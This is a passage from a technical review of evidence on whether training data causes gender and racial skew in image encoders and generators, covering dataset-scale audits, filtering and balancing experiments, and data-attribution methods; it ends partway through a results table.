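Researchers disagree about whether larger datasets make encoders more or less biased. Berg's team compared nine models and concluded that more data goes with less bias. They searched a collection of faces with neutral queries such as "a photo of a smart person", looked at the 1,000 best matches, and measured

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(actual share / desired share)

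The desired share is 50% for each gender, so a value of 0 means an even split. A value of 0.233 means that one gender makes up 0.5 × e^0.233, or 63%, of the results. Among image encoders of the same basic size (ViT-B/16), the value was 0.233 for the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, 0.259 for 15 million pairs from Flickr, and 0.292 for 5.6 million pairs from two other sources. The highest value, 0.292, corresponds to a share of 67%.

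Each of those three dataset sizes comes from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. The training method also mattered. Two models had the same architecture (ViT-L/14) and the same 15 million pairs, but one was also trained on a self-supervised task that used images without captions. Its MaxSkew was 0.206, lower than the other's 0.255 and close to the 0.202 of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was trained on 400 million pairs.

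*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) used a better-controlled set of models. Other researchers had trained 29 of its 43 CLIP models on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION image-text pairs to study the effect of scale, so the amount of data changes while the source stays nearly the same. Ghate's 131 models include the same 29.

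Wolfe's team tested whether CLIP ranked 1,004 computer-generated faces as people did on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness. When the training data grew from 80 million to 400 million image-text pairs, the resemblance to human ratings increased significantly for 17 attributes. From 400 million to 2 billion pairs, it did not increase significantly for most attributes, but it did for trustworthiness and sexuality, which are not visible in a face.

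Some of the increase reflects better vision, since an encoder that agrees with people about hair colour is accurate rather than biased. Agreeing with them about trustworthiness is bias, because the encoder can only have learned their prejudice. The team also found that the more people agreed about an attribute, the more closely CLIP matched their judgements, and that this agreement predicted the match better than any property of the model did. Widely shared impressions probably appear more consistently in web captions, so CLIP can learn them from fewer examples, while rarer or subtler ones may require billions of image-text pairs.

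Two audits compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reported that racist classifications of Black men became worse with the larger dataset. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, found that these classifications became worse or better with the larger dataset depending on the size of the encoder. They gave 14 OpenCLIP models portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt and with neutral expressions, and eight labels to choose from, including "human being", "animal", "thief" and "criminal".

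In the larger encoder (ViT-L/14), the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. In the smaller encoders (ViT-B), it fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. The result for the larger encoder comes from only three versions of one architecture, one of which was trained on the larger dataset.

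The test is also very sensitive to small differences in the labels' similarity scores. The program multiplies each similarity by 100 before turning it into a probability, so a label with a similarity of 0.23 gets 2.7 times the probability of one with 0.22. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or a different sentence could reverse the findings. The two datasets differ in more than size, and LAION's lower CLIP cut-off for the larger one could explain some of the increase.

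In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared the same two datasets using two encoder sizes and two sets of faces. They measured how unequally an encoder assigned words for crime and negative character traits to different groups. An encoder that labels 12% of one group as criminal and 8% of another has a skew of (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5. In 24 comparisons between the smaller and larger dataset, the skew rose in 14 and fell in 10, although they write that enlarging LAION increases bias uniformly. If each comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more increases would occur more than a quarter of the time.

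Al Sahili and colleagues do agree with Birhane's team about the larger encoder, in which the racial skew in crime words rose from 2.76 to 4.02 with one set of faces and from 2.18 to 4.64 with the other. Both teams used OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 models, so this confirms the result for other faces and labels but not for other models. The choice of labels greatly affected how often faces were given crime words. Al Sahili's team found crime words on 3% of the faces in one collection, while Birhane's team reports that ViT-L/14 applied "criminal" to 61% of White and 77% of Black faces.

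| Researchers | Pairs compared | Measure | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | 5.6 million to 400 million, from different sources | Gender balance of search results | Less skew |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 80 million to 2 billion, all LAION | Resemblance to people's first impressions | Stronger up to 400 million, then mostly stable |
| Birhane and colleagues | 400 million and 2 billion, both LAION | Probability of the label "criminal" | Higher in the larger encoder, lower in the smaller ones |
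| Al Sahili and colleagues | 400 million and 2 billion, both LAION | Unequal use of negative labels | Higher in 14 of 24 comparisons |
| Ghate and colleagues | 12 million to 5 billion, from many sources | Association with pleasantness | Slightly higher, p = 0.037 |

Ghate and colleagues say that their result contradicts Berg's, and it does. But the two teams measured different things, and an encoder could improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Of the five comparisons, Wolfe's is the most informative about dataset size because it varies little else. It suggests that more data from the same source helps an encoder learn the patterns in that source. If 80% of the pictures captioned "engineer" show men, collecting five times as many from the same websites would leave the share at about 80%, but the encoder would have more examples from which to learn it.

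### Why architecture may still matter

The 131 models allow only a limited test of whether architecture affects bias. All of them use transformers as text encoders. As image encoders, 17 use convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and nearly all the others use transformers, which divide it into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Ghate and colleagues tried giving each of the 55 architectures its own term in the regression, but it failed to converge, so they merged the architectures into eight families. The regression therefore accounts for differences within a family only by the number of parameters.

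An effect that doesn't reach p < 0.01 may still be nonzero. One architecture family had a coefficient of 0.158 (p = 0.041, 95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.309), which would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The upper end of that interval is almost as large as LAION's coefficient. With seven architecture families in the regression, one such result could easily be chance, but the data don't exclude a moderate effect.

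The regression could also miss an effect of architecture that depends on the dataset, because it only adds the two contributions together. Al Sahili and colleagues may have found such an effect. When they moved from the smaller to the larger encoder, the gender skew in crime words fell from 1.19 to 0.23 in OpenAI's models but rose from 0.45 to 2.18 in those trained on LAION-400M. Opposite changes can cancel out when averaged, which may explain the coefficient of 0.010 for the number of parameters.

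The same figures are evidence that training data influences skew. The larger encoders from OpenAI and OpenCLIP have the same design and were each trained on about 400 million pairs, yet their skews are 0.23 and 2.18. In *Data Matters Most*, the larger encoder shows more gender skew with LAION on five of six measures, although the abstract states that LAION improves gender fairness. The comparison between the OpenAI and OpenCLIP encoders is imperfect because the two developers may have trained for different lengths of time or with different settings. The skew is also unstable when a label is rare. When an encoder applies crime words to only 3% of faces, a skew of 2.18 can mean that it applied them to 4.6% of one gender and 1.4% of the other.

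None of these encoders generates images. Ghate and colleagues suggest that architecture mattered little because their models do not process data as extensively as text-to-image systems do. An encoder has no sampler or image tokenizer, so comparing encoders cannot show whether a diffusion model and an autoregressive model would learn different biases from the same image-text pairs. An encoder that associates women with pleasantness can also associate engineers with men. Girrbach and colleagues predicted CLIP's gender associations for individual words from counts in LAION-400M, which is closer to the question of who appears in a picture, but only testing a generator can show whether an encoder's associations affect the images it generates.

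## Experiments that change the training data

Changing a model's training data is a more direct test than audits and comparisons, which leave the data unchanged. If the people in the model's images then change too, the data can influence the skew in who is depicted, but this does not prove that the original data caused the original skew.

Suppose only 5% of the engineers an image generator draws are women, entirely because its text encoder places "engineer" close to "man". Its developers then train it further on thousands of pictures of female engineers, and the share of women rises to 50%. The further training corrected the skew even though the original training pictures did not cause it.

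### Filtering and reweighting at OpenAI

Before training DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from its hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports a test of these filters on GLIDE, an earlier image generator. OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more images of men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

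OpenAI suggests two reasons. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the filters may themselves be biased. The company had set the filters to miss as little as possible, so they removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

To measure the effect on a larger scale, OpenAI counted words in the captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI gives no figures for the people in the generated pictures. The change in captions seems too small to explain the change in pictures of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up 86 / (86 + 94), or 48%, of their uses afterwards. Even if the filters removed female executives more often than other women, they would have had to remove nearly nine in ten of them, and no male executives, to reduce women from, say, 30% of the CEO pictures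 to 5%. More likely, the network or the sampler exaggerated a smaller change in the data, or OpenAI looked at too few pictures to measure the change well.

OpenAI then corrected for the filters by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight:

1. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset.
2. It gave each remaining picture the weight P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture). A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
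3. During training, it multiplied the error on each picture by this weight. A weight of 4 has the same effect as showing the picture four times.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that has equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter that removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. In the real dataset, the weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model.

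This is good evidence that filtering the data added to the skew, since the two models differed only in their data and the effect shrank when OpenAI reversed the change. But the experiment does not explain why the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, because the weights restored the original mix of pictures, whatever its balance. OpenAI expected that most of this earlier skew reflected the training data, but did not test that.

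For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic content, partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

### Fine-tuning on balanced synthetic pictures

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at Runway, a company that makes image and video generators, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL on 89,000 additional pictures. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion XL from 89,000 prompts, which combined 170 professions with 57 ethnicities, different ages and an almost equal split of women and men.

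The researchers fine-tuned each model twice on the same pictures, once with captions that included the words for gender and ethnicity and once with those words removed. They then generated ten pictures from each model for each of 340 prompts that mentioned neither. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the people in the pictures. Its gender labels matched the researchers' own on 99.9% of 750 pictures. The table shows the percentage of women, with the ratio of women to men in brackets.

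| Generator | Before fine-tuning | Gender and ethnicity in captions | Neither in captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31 (0.45) | 47 (0.89) | 61 (1.57) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32 (0.46) | 31 (0.45) | 38 (0.61) |

The pictures were the same in both versions, so the captions caused the difference between the last two columns. Leaving gender words out of the captions raised the share of women by 14 percentage points in one generator and 7 in the other. This fits what Seshadri and colleagues had inferred from web data, that the network can link a woman captioned "a female doctor" to the word "female" without changing how it represents doctors.

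Captions with gender words still raised the share in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 31% to 47%, so the network did not treat "female" and "doctor" as completely separate. In Stable Diffusion XL, these captions changed almost nothing. Esposito and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably arose because Stable Diffusion XL had generated the training images itself, so it had little to learn from captions that resembled the original prompts. The image-caption pairs contained something new only when the captions left out the gender words.

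The team counted a ratio of women to men below 0.8 as bias against women. The ratio of 1.57 passes, but the corresponding ratio of men to women is 0.64, which would fail if the same threshold were applied to men. The ratios also combine all the prompts, so they don't show whether any particular profession became balanced.

Further experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures with different mixes of skin tones. Before fine-tuning, 18% of the people it generated had dark skin. The share was 81% after training on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin, 6% after training on the same number with light skin, and 34% after training on equal numbers of light, medium and dark. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the differences between these three results, since all three models were fine-tuned. The exact percentages are unreliable, however, because BLIP-2 was used both to sort the training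 pictures and to label the output, and its skin-tone labels matched the team's only 63.4% of the time.

Fine-tuning on only 11,900 images reversed a bias that had remained after training on a far larger dataset. Fine-tuning is therefore a promising remedy, but it is a poor test of where the bias came from, because it could probably override a bias from the text encoder just as easily.

### Training on equal numbers of women and men

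Training a generator from the start on balanced data is a better test of whether bias comes from the training data. *Gaussian Harmony* (Pal, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) did this with diffusion models that generate faces without prompts, which rules out captions and text encoders as causes. The models were trained on random subsets of two face datasets, FairFace and FFHQ, in which exactly half of the faces were male. The model trained on balanced FairFace still generated more men than women, and the one trained on balanced FFHQ generated more women than men.

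Pal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model itself introduces bias. But one of the two models generated more men and the other more women, so diffusion has no built-in preference for men. The training images contained equal numbers of women and men, so something else in them must have determined the direction of the bias.

Equal numbers leave several other properties of the data uncontrolled:

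- **Variety within a group.** If the men in a dataset look more alike than the women, a network may find them easier to learn and draw them more often.
- **Other attributes.** The team seems to have balanced gender, age and race one at a time. In a set with equal numbers of women and men, the women may still be younger or the photographs of them sharper.
- **The amount of data.** Balancing by removing pictures leaves a smaller dataset. The balanced FairFace model produced less realistic faces than the one trained on the full set, by a standard measure of the distance between real and generated pictures (22.5 against 19.8 for women, where lower is better).
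- **Signs of editing.** *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) balanced groups by adding synthetic pictures to real ones. A captioning model then learned to use traces of the editing as a clue to gender.

In a text-to-image model, the encoder is uncontrolled too, which is why *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) combined balanced pictures with a biased text embedding.

The lean could also come from errors by the classifier that labelled the faces. If it mistook 10% of women for men and 4% of men for women, a generator that drew equal numbers would appear to draw 53% men (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.10). For the full datasets, Pal and colleagues allowed for such errors by running the same classifier on real faces. In the balanced experiment, however, they seem to have compared its labels for the generated faces with an exact 50%. They show the results only in charts, so it is hard to judge whether errors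 of this size could explain the lean.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, measured the change from data to output more carefully, though not on balanced data. They trained diffusion models without prompts on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labels for each face. They then used one classifier on both 10,000 generated faces and the real faces they had held back. For each attribute, they calculated

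shift = |share in generated pictures − share in real pictures|

The shift averaged 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald". It was at least 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" and "smiling". The team attributes this difference to the classifier, which gives each face a score and applies a cut-off. Few faces score close to the cut-off for "male", but many do for "young", so a slight change in how the generated faces look can move many of them across it.

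On this evidence, a large diffusion model can copy the gender balance of its data almost exactly when it runs without a prompt or guidance. The conflict with *Gaussian Harmony* could come from differences in the datasets, classifiers or networks. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), for instance, a shallow network trained on 90% sixes and 10% nines roughly kept those proportions, while deeper networks exaggerated the imbalance.

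### Balancing the data of an image-text encoder

The largest experiment with balanced data used encoders. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI dataset. They distinguished representation bias, a general lean towards one gender, from association bias, a link between gender and an occupation.

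Their algorithm chooses a weight q between 0 and 1 for each pair, which sets the probability of keeping it. It aims to satisfy two conditions:

|average of q · (s − π)| ≤ ε

|average of q · (s − π) · y| ≤ ε, for every occupation

Here s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 if it shows or mentions a man, π is the desired share of women, y is 1 if the pair involves the occupation, and ε is a small tolerance. For example, if 100 pictures of engineers show 20 women and 80 men, and the desired share is one half, each picture of a woman contributes +0.5 and each picture of a man −0.5, for a total of −30. Keeping all the pictures of women and a quarter of those of men leaves 20 of each and brings the total to zero. Balancing removed about 10% of the pairs across the whole dataset.

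A second version of the data also removed links between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. The team reasoned that an encoder could still associate pilots with men after balancing, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. This version reduced the overall gender skew further but was less effective at reducing links between gender and occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

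The team also switched between original and balanced data partway through training. The model's overall gender skew mostly matched whichever data came last, even if that data made up only 10% of the training. Its association between gender and occupations depended on the total time spent on balanced data, early or late. If generators learn in the same way, a short round of fine-tuning like Runway's could quickly change how many women appear overall but have much less effect on how many appear in images of engineers.

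Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested balancing at a larger scale by training two models of a newer type, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples each. They showed each model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. The score is the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
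|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A score of 38.8 means that the model chose one gender 69% of the time, and a score of 29.9 means 65%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the largest gap, depending on the test pictures. Both models were trained from scratch, each on its own version of the data, so this result shows that the links the team removed had caused part of the bias.

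Most of the bias remained after balancing, but it does not have to come from the architecture. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues identified gender and occupation automatically, so the labels must have missed some cases, and no list of related objects can cover every difference between pictures of men and women. They conclude that balancing helps but is insufficient. They tested only encoders, so the size of the effect could be quite different in an image generator.

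### Captions rewritten by language models

If captions influence bias as much as the Runway experiment suggests, rewriting them should affect it too. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared MSCOCO's short human captions with three sets of longer ones that language models had written or expanded for the same pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned a captioning model on each set.

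One measure is gender leakage. A classifier guesses the gender of the person in a picture from the caption alone. The score is its accuracy on generated captions minus its accuracy on human captions, in percentage points.

| Captions | Average length in tokens | Leakage in the captions | Leakage in the trained model's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (MSCOCO) | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
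| FuseCap | 40 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that gender bias increases as captions become more descriptive. The rewritten captions named the wrong gender in 1.4 to 3.2% of cases, which is a clear fault. Leakage is harder to interpret, because a caption of 166 tokens gives a classifier far more information than one of 11. Accurately mentioning that a woman is wearing a dress, for example, raises leakage.

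Training an image generator on rewritten captions could reduce or increase its bias, depending on whether the captioner names women's jobs or only describes their clothes. The experiment tested captioning models, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

No published experiment seems to have trained two otherwise identical generators, one on original captions and one on rewritten captions, and then counted the women and men in their pictures. OpenAI trained suitable models for its work on DALL-E 3 but reported only how well the pictures matched their captions. There also seems to be no controlled experiment comparing licensed data with scraped data. Some developers license pictures instead of scraping them, but comparing their products with others would not isolate the effect of licensing, because the architectures, captions and tuning would also differ.

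### Generated pictures in the training data

Web-scraped datasets now contain many AI-generated pictures. If those pictures are more skewed than photographs, each new model could learn a stronger skew than the last. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pictures in two datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained CLIP models on 2.8 million image-caption pairs from Google Conceptual Captions, and captioning models on MSCOCO.

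Bias did not rise consistently as the share of generated pictures in the training data grew. The gap in the CLIP models' accuracy at finding pictures from captions narrowed between women and men, widened between age groups, and stayed the same between skin tones. About half of the tests showed no clear trend. In one captioning model, leakage of skin tone rose from 1.1 to 3.1, but leakage of gender showed no trend.

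Chen and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's blurred faces hid some demographic cues, and that the original datasets were already about as skewed as the generated pictures. Their use of the original captions as prompts may also have mattered, because Seshadri's team found that Stable Diffusion hardly amplifies gender skew when prompted with training captions. People who post generated pictures online often write shorter prompts, so the pictures that reach future datasets may be more skewed than those in the simulation.

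Results from experiments with other kinds of model also conflict. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that the effect of generated training data on bias in image classifiers depended on the dataset, the architecture and the quality of the generator. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that training language models on synthetic text consistently strengthened links between gender and occupation.

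When a diffusion model is trained repeatedly on its own pictures, its depiction of gender can change even if the captions never mention gender. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) measured this with 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and linked the change to a steady rise in colour saturation, so a property unrelated to people may affect who appears in the pictures.

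Training a model on its own images can reduce variety even when demographic groups are balanced. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 five times on 900 faces, 30 from each of 30 combinations of gender, race and age. Image quality stayed stable when they used only real photographs. When they included the model's own images, the faces became distorted by the fifth round, even if only one training image in 30 was generated. When more than a tenth were generated, the faces also became very similar, although every round included the same number from each group.

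## Attributing bias to particular training images

Data attribution estimates how a generator's output would change if it had been trained without certain images. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for a generated picture if a model retrained without them can't produce that picture. Most methods explain one picture at a time, which suits disputes about copyright. Explaining a skew requires attributing a number measured across many pictures, such as the share of women in a generator's pictures of engineers.

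### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

Let F be the measured number. The leave-one-out effect of a source of training data, which can be a single picture or a whole website, is

effect of source i = F(all sources) − F(all sources except i)

In a hypothetical example, an image generator already trained on other pictures learns from up to three more sources. A stock-photo site and a news archive contain very similar pictures of engineers, most of them men. An engineering society's website shows many women.

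| Sources added | Women among generated engineers |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Stock site | 18% |
| News archive | 18% |
| Society | 60% |
| Stock site and news archive | 18% |
| Stock site and society | 30% |
| News archive and society | 30% |
| All three | 30% |

If the developers leave out only the stock site, the share of women stays at 30%, because the news archive supplies the same kind of picture. The stock site's leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, and so is the news archive's. Leaving out only the society lowers the share to 18%, so its effect is 30 − 18 = +12 points. By this measure, no source reduces the share of women, but leaving out both the stock site and the news archive would double it to 60%.

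The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging over all combinations of sources:

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [F(S with i) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of sources, S runs over every combination of the other sources, including none, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of combinations as large as S. The result is the same as adding the sources in every possible order and averaging the change that source i makes when its turn comes. The stock site's turn comes at different points in the six possible orders:

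- In two orders it comes first and lowers the share from 42% to 18%, a change of −24 each time.
- In one order it follows only the society and lowers the share from 60% to 30%, a change of −30.
- In the other three orders the news archive is already there, and the stock site changes nothing.

The average is (−24 − 24 − 30) / 6 = −13 points. The news archive also gets −13, and the society gets +14. These values add up to −12, the change from 42% to 30%. The calculation does not divide the initial 42% among the sources, since that comes from the generator's earlier training, its text encoder and its design.

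### Avoiding the retraining

Calculating exact leave-one-out effects for n sources requires n + 1 trained models. Exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ, which is 8 models for three sources and more than a quadrillion for fifty. LAION-5B has billions of image-text pairs, and training a single diffusion model can take hundreds of days on one graphics processor, according to *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore approximate the models they don't train.

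Gradient-based methods need only the finished model. For each training picture they compute a gradient, g_i, which lists how the model's error on that picture would respond to a small change in each weight. They compute another gradient, g_F, for the measured number. An influence function combines the two:

influence of picture i ≈ g_F · H⁻¹ g_i

H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. The score is large when learning from picture i moves the weights in a direction that also changes F. Apart from its sign and scale, the score is a first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect, as *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) explains for diffusion models.

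A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. TRAK, a widely used method, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. Even so, for a model trained on about 100,000 MSCOCO pictures, TRAK needed 290 gigabytes of storage, fifteen times as much as the pictures themselves.

Adapting TRAK to diffusion models has involved some guesswork. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced D-TRAK, a variant that replaces the usual training error with a quantity that has no theoretical justification. D-TRAK worked better than TRAK, but the paper does not satisfactorily explain why. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) proposed another variant, DAS. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) concluded that influence functions can identify important training images but need more work before they can accurately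 predict what a retrained model would do.

Machine unlearning offers another shortcut. It adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Unlearning each training picture in turn would take too long, so Wang and colleagues unlearn the generated picture instead:

1. They change the weights so that the model's error on the generated picture rises, with a penalty that protects the rest of its knowledge.
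2. They measure how much the error has risen on each training picture.
3. They rank the training pictures by that rise, on the assumption that the model forgets the most influential ones along with the generated picture.

With 100,000 training pictures, this takes more than two hours for each generated picture.

Lin and colleagues approximate the retraining. They prune the finished model by deleting its smallest weights, then briefly fine-tune the smaller model on many combinations of sources. They estimate the Shapley values from this sample of combinations.

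### Which celebrities make generated faces more diverse

Lin's team used this method to attribute properties of a diffusion model's whole output, which they believe nobody had done before. One of their three tests concerns demographic diversity. They trained a model on 895 photographs of 50 celebrities from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and treated each celebrity as a source. They sorted 1,024 generated faces into 20 clusters of similar faces and measured diversity as entropy:

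entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of faces in cluster k. Entropy is zero if all faces fall into one cluster and highest if they are spread evenly over all 20. Pruning reduced the model from 274 million weights to 71 million. Each combination of celebrities then took 23 minutes, about a tenth of the time for full retraining.

To check the scores, the team trained the full model from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the celebrities. They predicted each model's diversity by adding up the scores of the celebrities it had trained on, then compared the predicted order of the models with the real one. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 100% means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

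| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from pruned models | 26% |
| Closest match in raw pixels | 22% |
| TRAK | 3% |
| Leave-one-out effects | −1% |
| D-TRAK | −27% |

The Shapley values did best, but only slightly better than a crude comparison of pixels. D-TRAK's predictions tended to run in the wrong direction.

The team also retrained the model without the 20 celebrities who had the highest Shapley values, and diversity fell by 7.8%. Removing 20 celebrities chosen by pixel similarity lowered it by 6.6%. Removing 20 chosen by a gradient-based method barely changed it, so the number of people removed does not alone explain the fall. When the team kept only the 30 highest-scoring celebrities, diversity rose by 20%. The highest-scoring celebrities tended to come from outside the largest demographic clusters.

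In a small dataset, then, the choice of people affects how varied the generated faces are. But an image model formed the clusters from overall appearance, so they may partly reflect pose or background. Entropy is also the same for 90% men and 90% women, so it can't be used to tell which group is overrepresented. The same method could attribute the share of women instead, since F can be any number measured on the output.

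The 26% may understate how good the Shapley values are, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how this randomness lowers the measured correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset of the data, and λ is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a method with perfect predictions would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. λ is unknown for Lin's face generator. Vary and colleagues can correct for the noise with between a half and a fifth as many training runs as the usual five-run procedure, but the test still requires many models and remains limited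 to small ones.

*MAGIC* (2025) describes the random part of a model's behaviour as fundamentally unattributable to data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affect the whole range of results over repeated training runs. For a gender skew, this would mean predicting a range for the share of women in generated images instead of one figure.

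### Attribution for generators trained on web data

No published study seems to have used attribution to trace a web-trained generator's gender skew to its training images, though some recent methods could be adapted to do so. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) attributes a single concept in an image, rather than the whole image, to training images. One version of the method measures the average probability that a concept appears in the images a model generates from a prompt. For the prompt "an engineer" and the concept "woman", this is the share of women among the generated engineers.

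The Concept-TRAK team trained a model on CelebA-HQ and checked whether the ten highest-scoring training images matched a generated face on three labels. For the label "male", 93% matched, compared with 96% for ordinary TRAK. On a combination of labels missing from the training data, Concept-TRAK did better, scoring 100% against TRAK's 70%. But searching for images with the right label would also have scored 100%. The test also doesn't show whether removing the images would change how many men the model draws. The team also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100,000 LAION pictures, a tiny part of that model's training data.

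Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) present their method in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* as the first successful use of attribution on a model as large as Stable Diffusion. They ran the slow unlearning method on 5,000 generated images, comparing each with a sample of its 100,000 nearest neighbours in LAION-400M, and then trained a fast search to imitate the resulting rankings. Retraining Stable Diffusion was impractical, so their test on it shows only that the fast search agrees with the slow method, which could itself be wrong.

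When the smaller MSCOCO model was retrained without the 500 images that an improved version of the unlearning method ranked highest, its error on the generated picture rose by 0.0058. Removing 500 random images instead raised it by 0.0035, so more than half of the increase came from retraining itself rather than from losing the influential images. The difference was clearer with 4,000 images removed, when the error rose by 0.0107 for the highest-ranked images and 0.0035 for random ones.

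Rankings like these do little to explain a skew. One image always comes first, even if a million others had almost as much influence. As Wang and colleagues point out, a ranking does not show how strong the influence is or whether it comes from a few images or many.

### A skew without culprit images

Suppose a dataset has a million pictures of engineers, 200,000 of which show women, and a generator copies this share exactly. Removing one picture of a man raises the share of women from 20% to 20.00002%. Researchers would have to generate about four trillion pictures to measure this change with a standard error no larger than the change itself. Removing 600,000 pictures of men would bring the share to 50%, so the pictures of men cause the skew together, even though none of them has a noticeable effect alone.

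*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) found a similar effect for individual generated pictures. Dai and Gifford trained groups of about 22 small diffusion models, each on roughly half of a dataset, and generated pictures by averaging the models' predictions. To remove a source of data, they switched off every model that had trained on it, which let them test every source without retraining.

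The datasets ranged from 256 to 162,770 pictures. Removing any one source changed a generated picture less when the dataset was larger. With large datasets, even removing a training picture that closely resembled the generated one often made no visible difference, so resemblance is a poor guide to influence. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed identical in every pixel no matter which source was removed.

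Dai and Gifford extrapolate that with 100 million training images, no single source would make a perceptible difference. That is about 600 times as many as in their largest experiment, so the exact figure is uncertain. They also removed only one source at a time, so their results do not rule out large effects from removing many sources together.

### Attributing a skew to groups of images

Removing a whole group of images, such as all those from stock-photo sites, reveals more about a skew than removing a single image. Adding up the scores of single images does not reliably predict the effect of removing the group. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the real ones but could be far off in size. They also showed that the correlation need not hold in general.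 In the example with three sources, the leave-one-out effects of the stock site and the news archive add up to zero, but their joint effect is −30 points.

In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) make a model unlearn a whole group of training images, then measure how much less probable a given generated image becomes. To test the method, they also retrained models without each group and checked how often GUDA and retraining identified the same group as most influential. The groups were the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 16 art styles on which they had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

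| Method | Correct object class | Correct art style |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the group (GUDA) | 72.7% | 45.6% |
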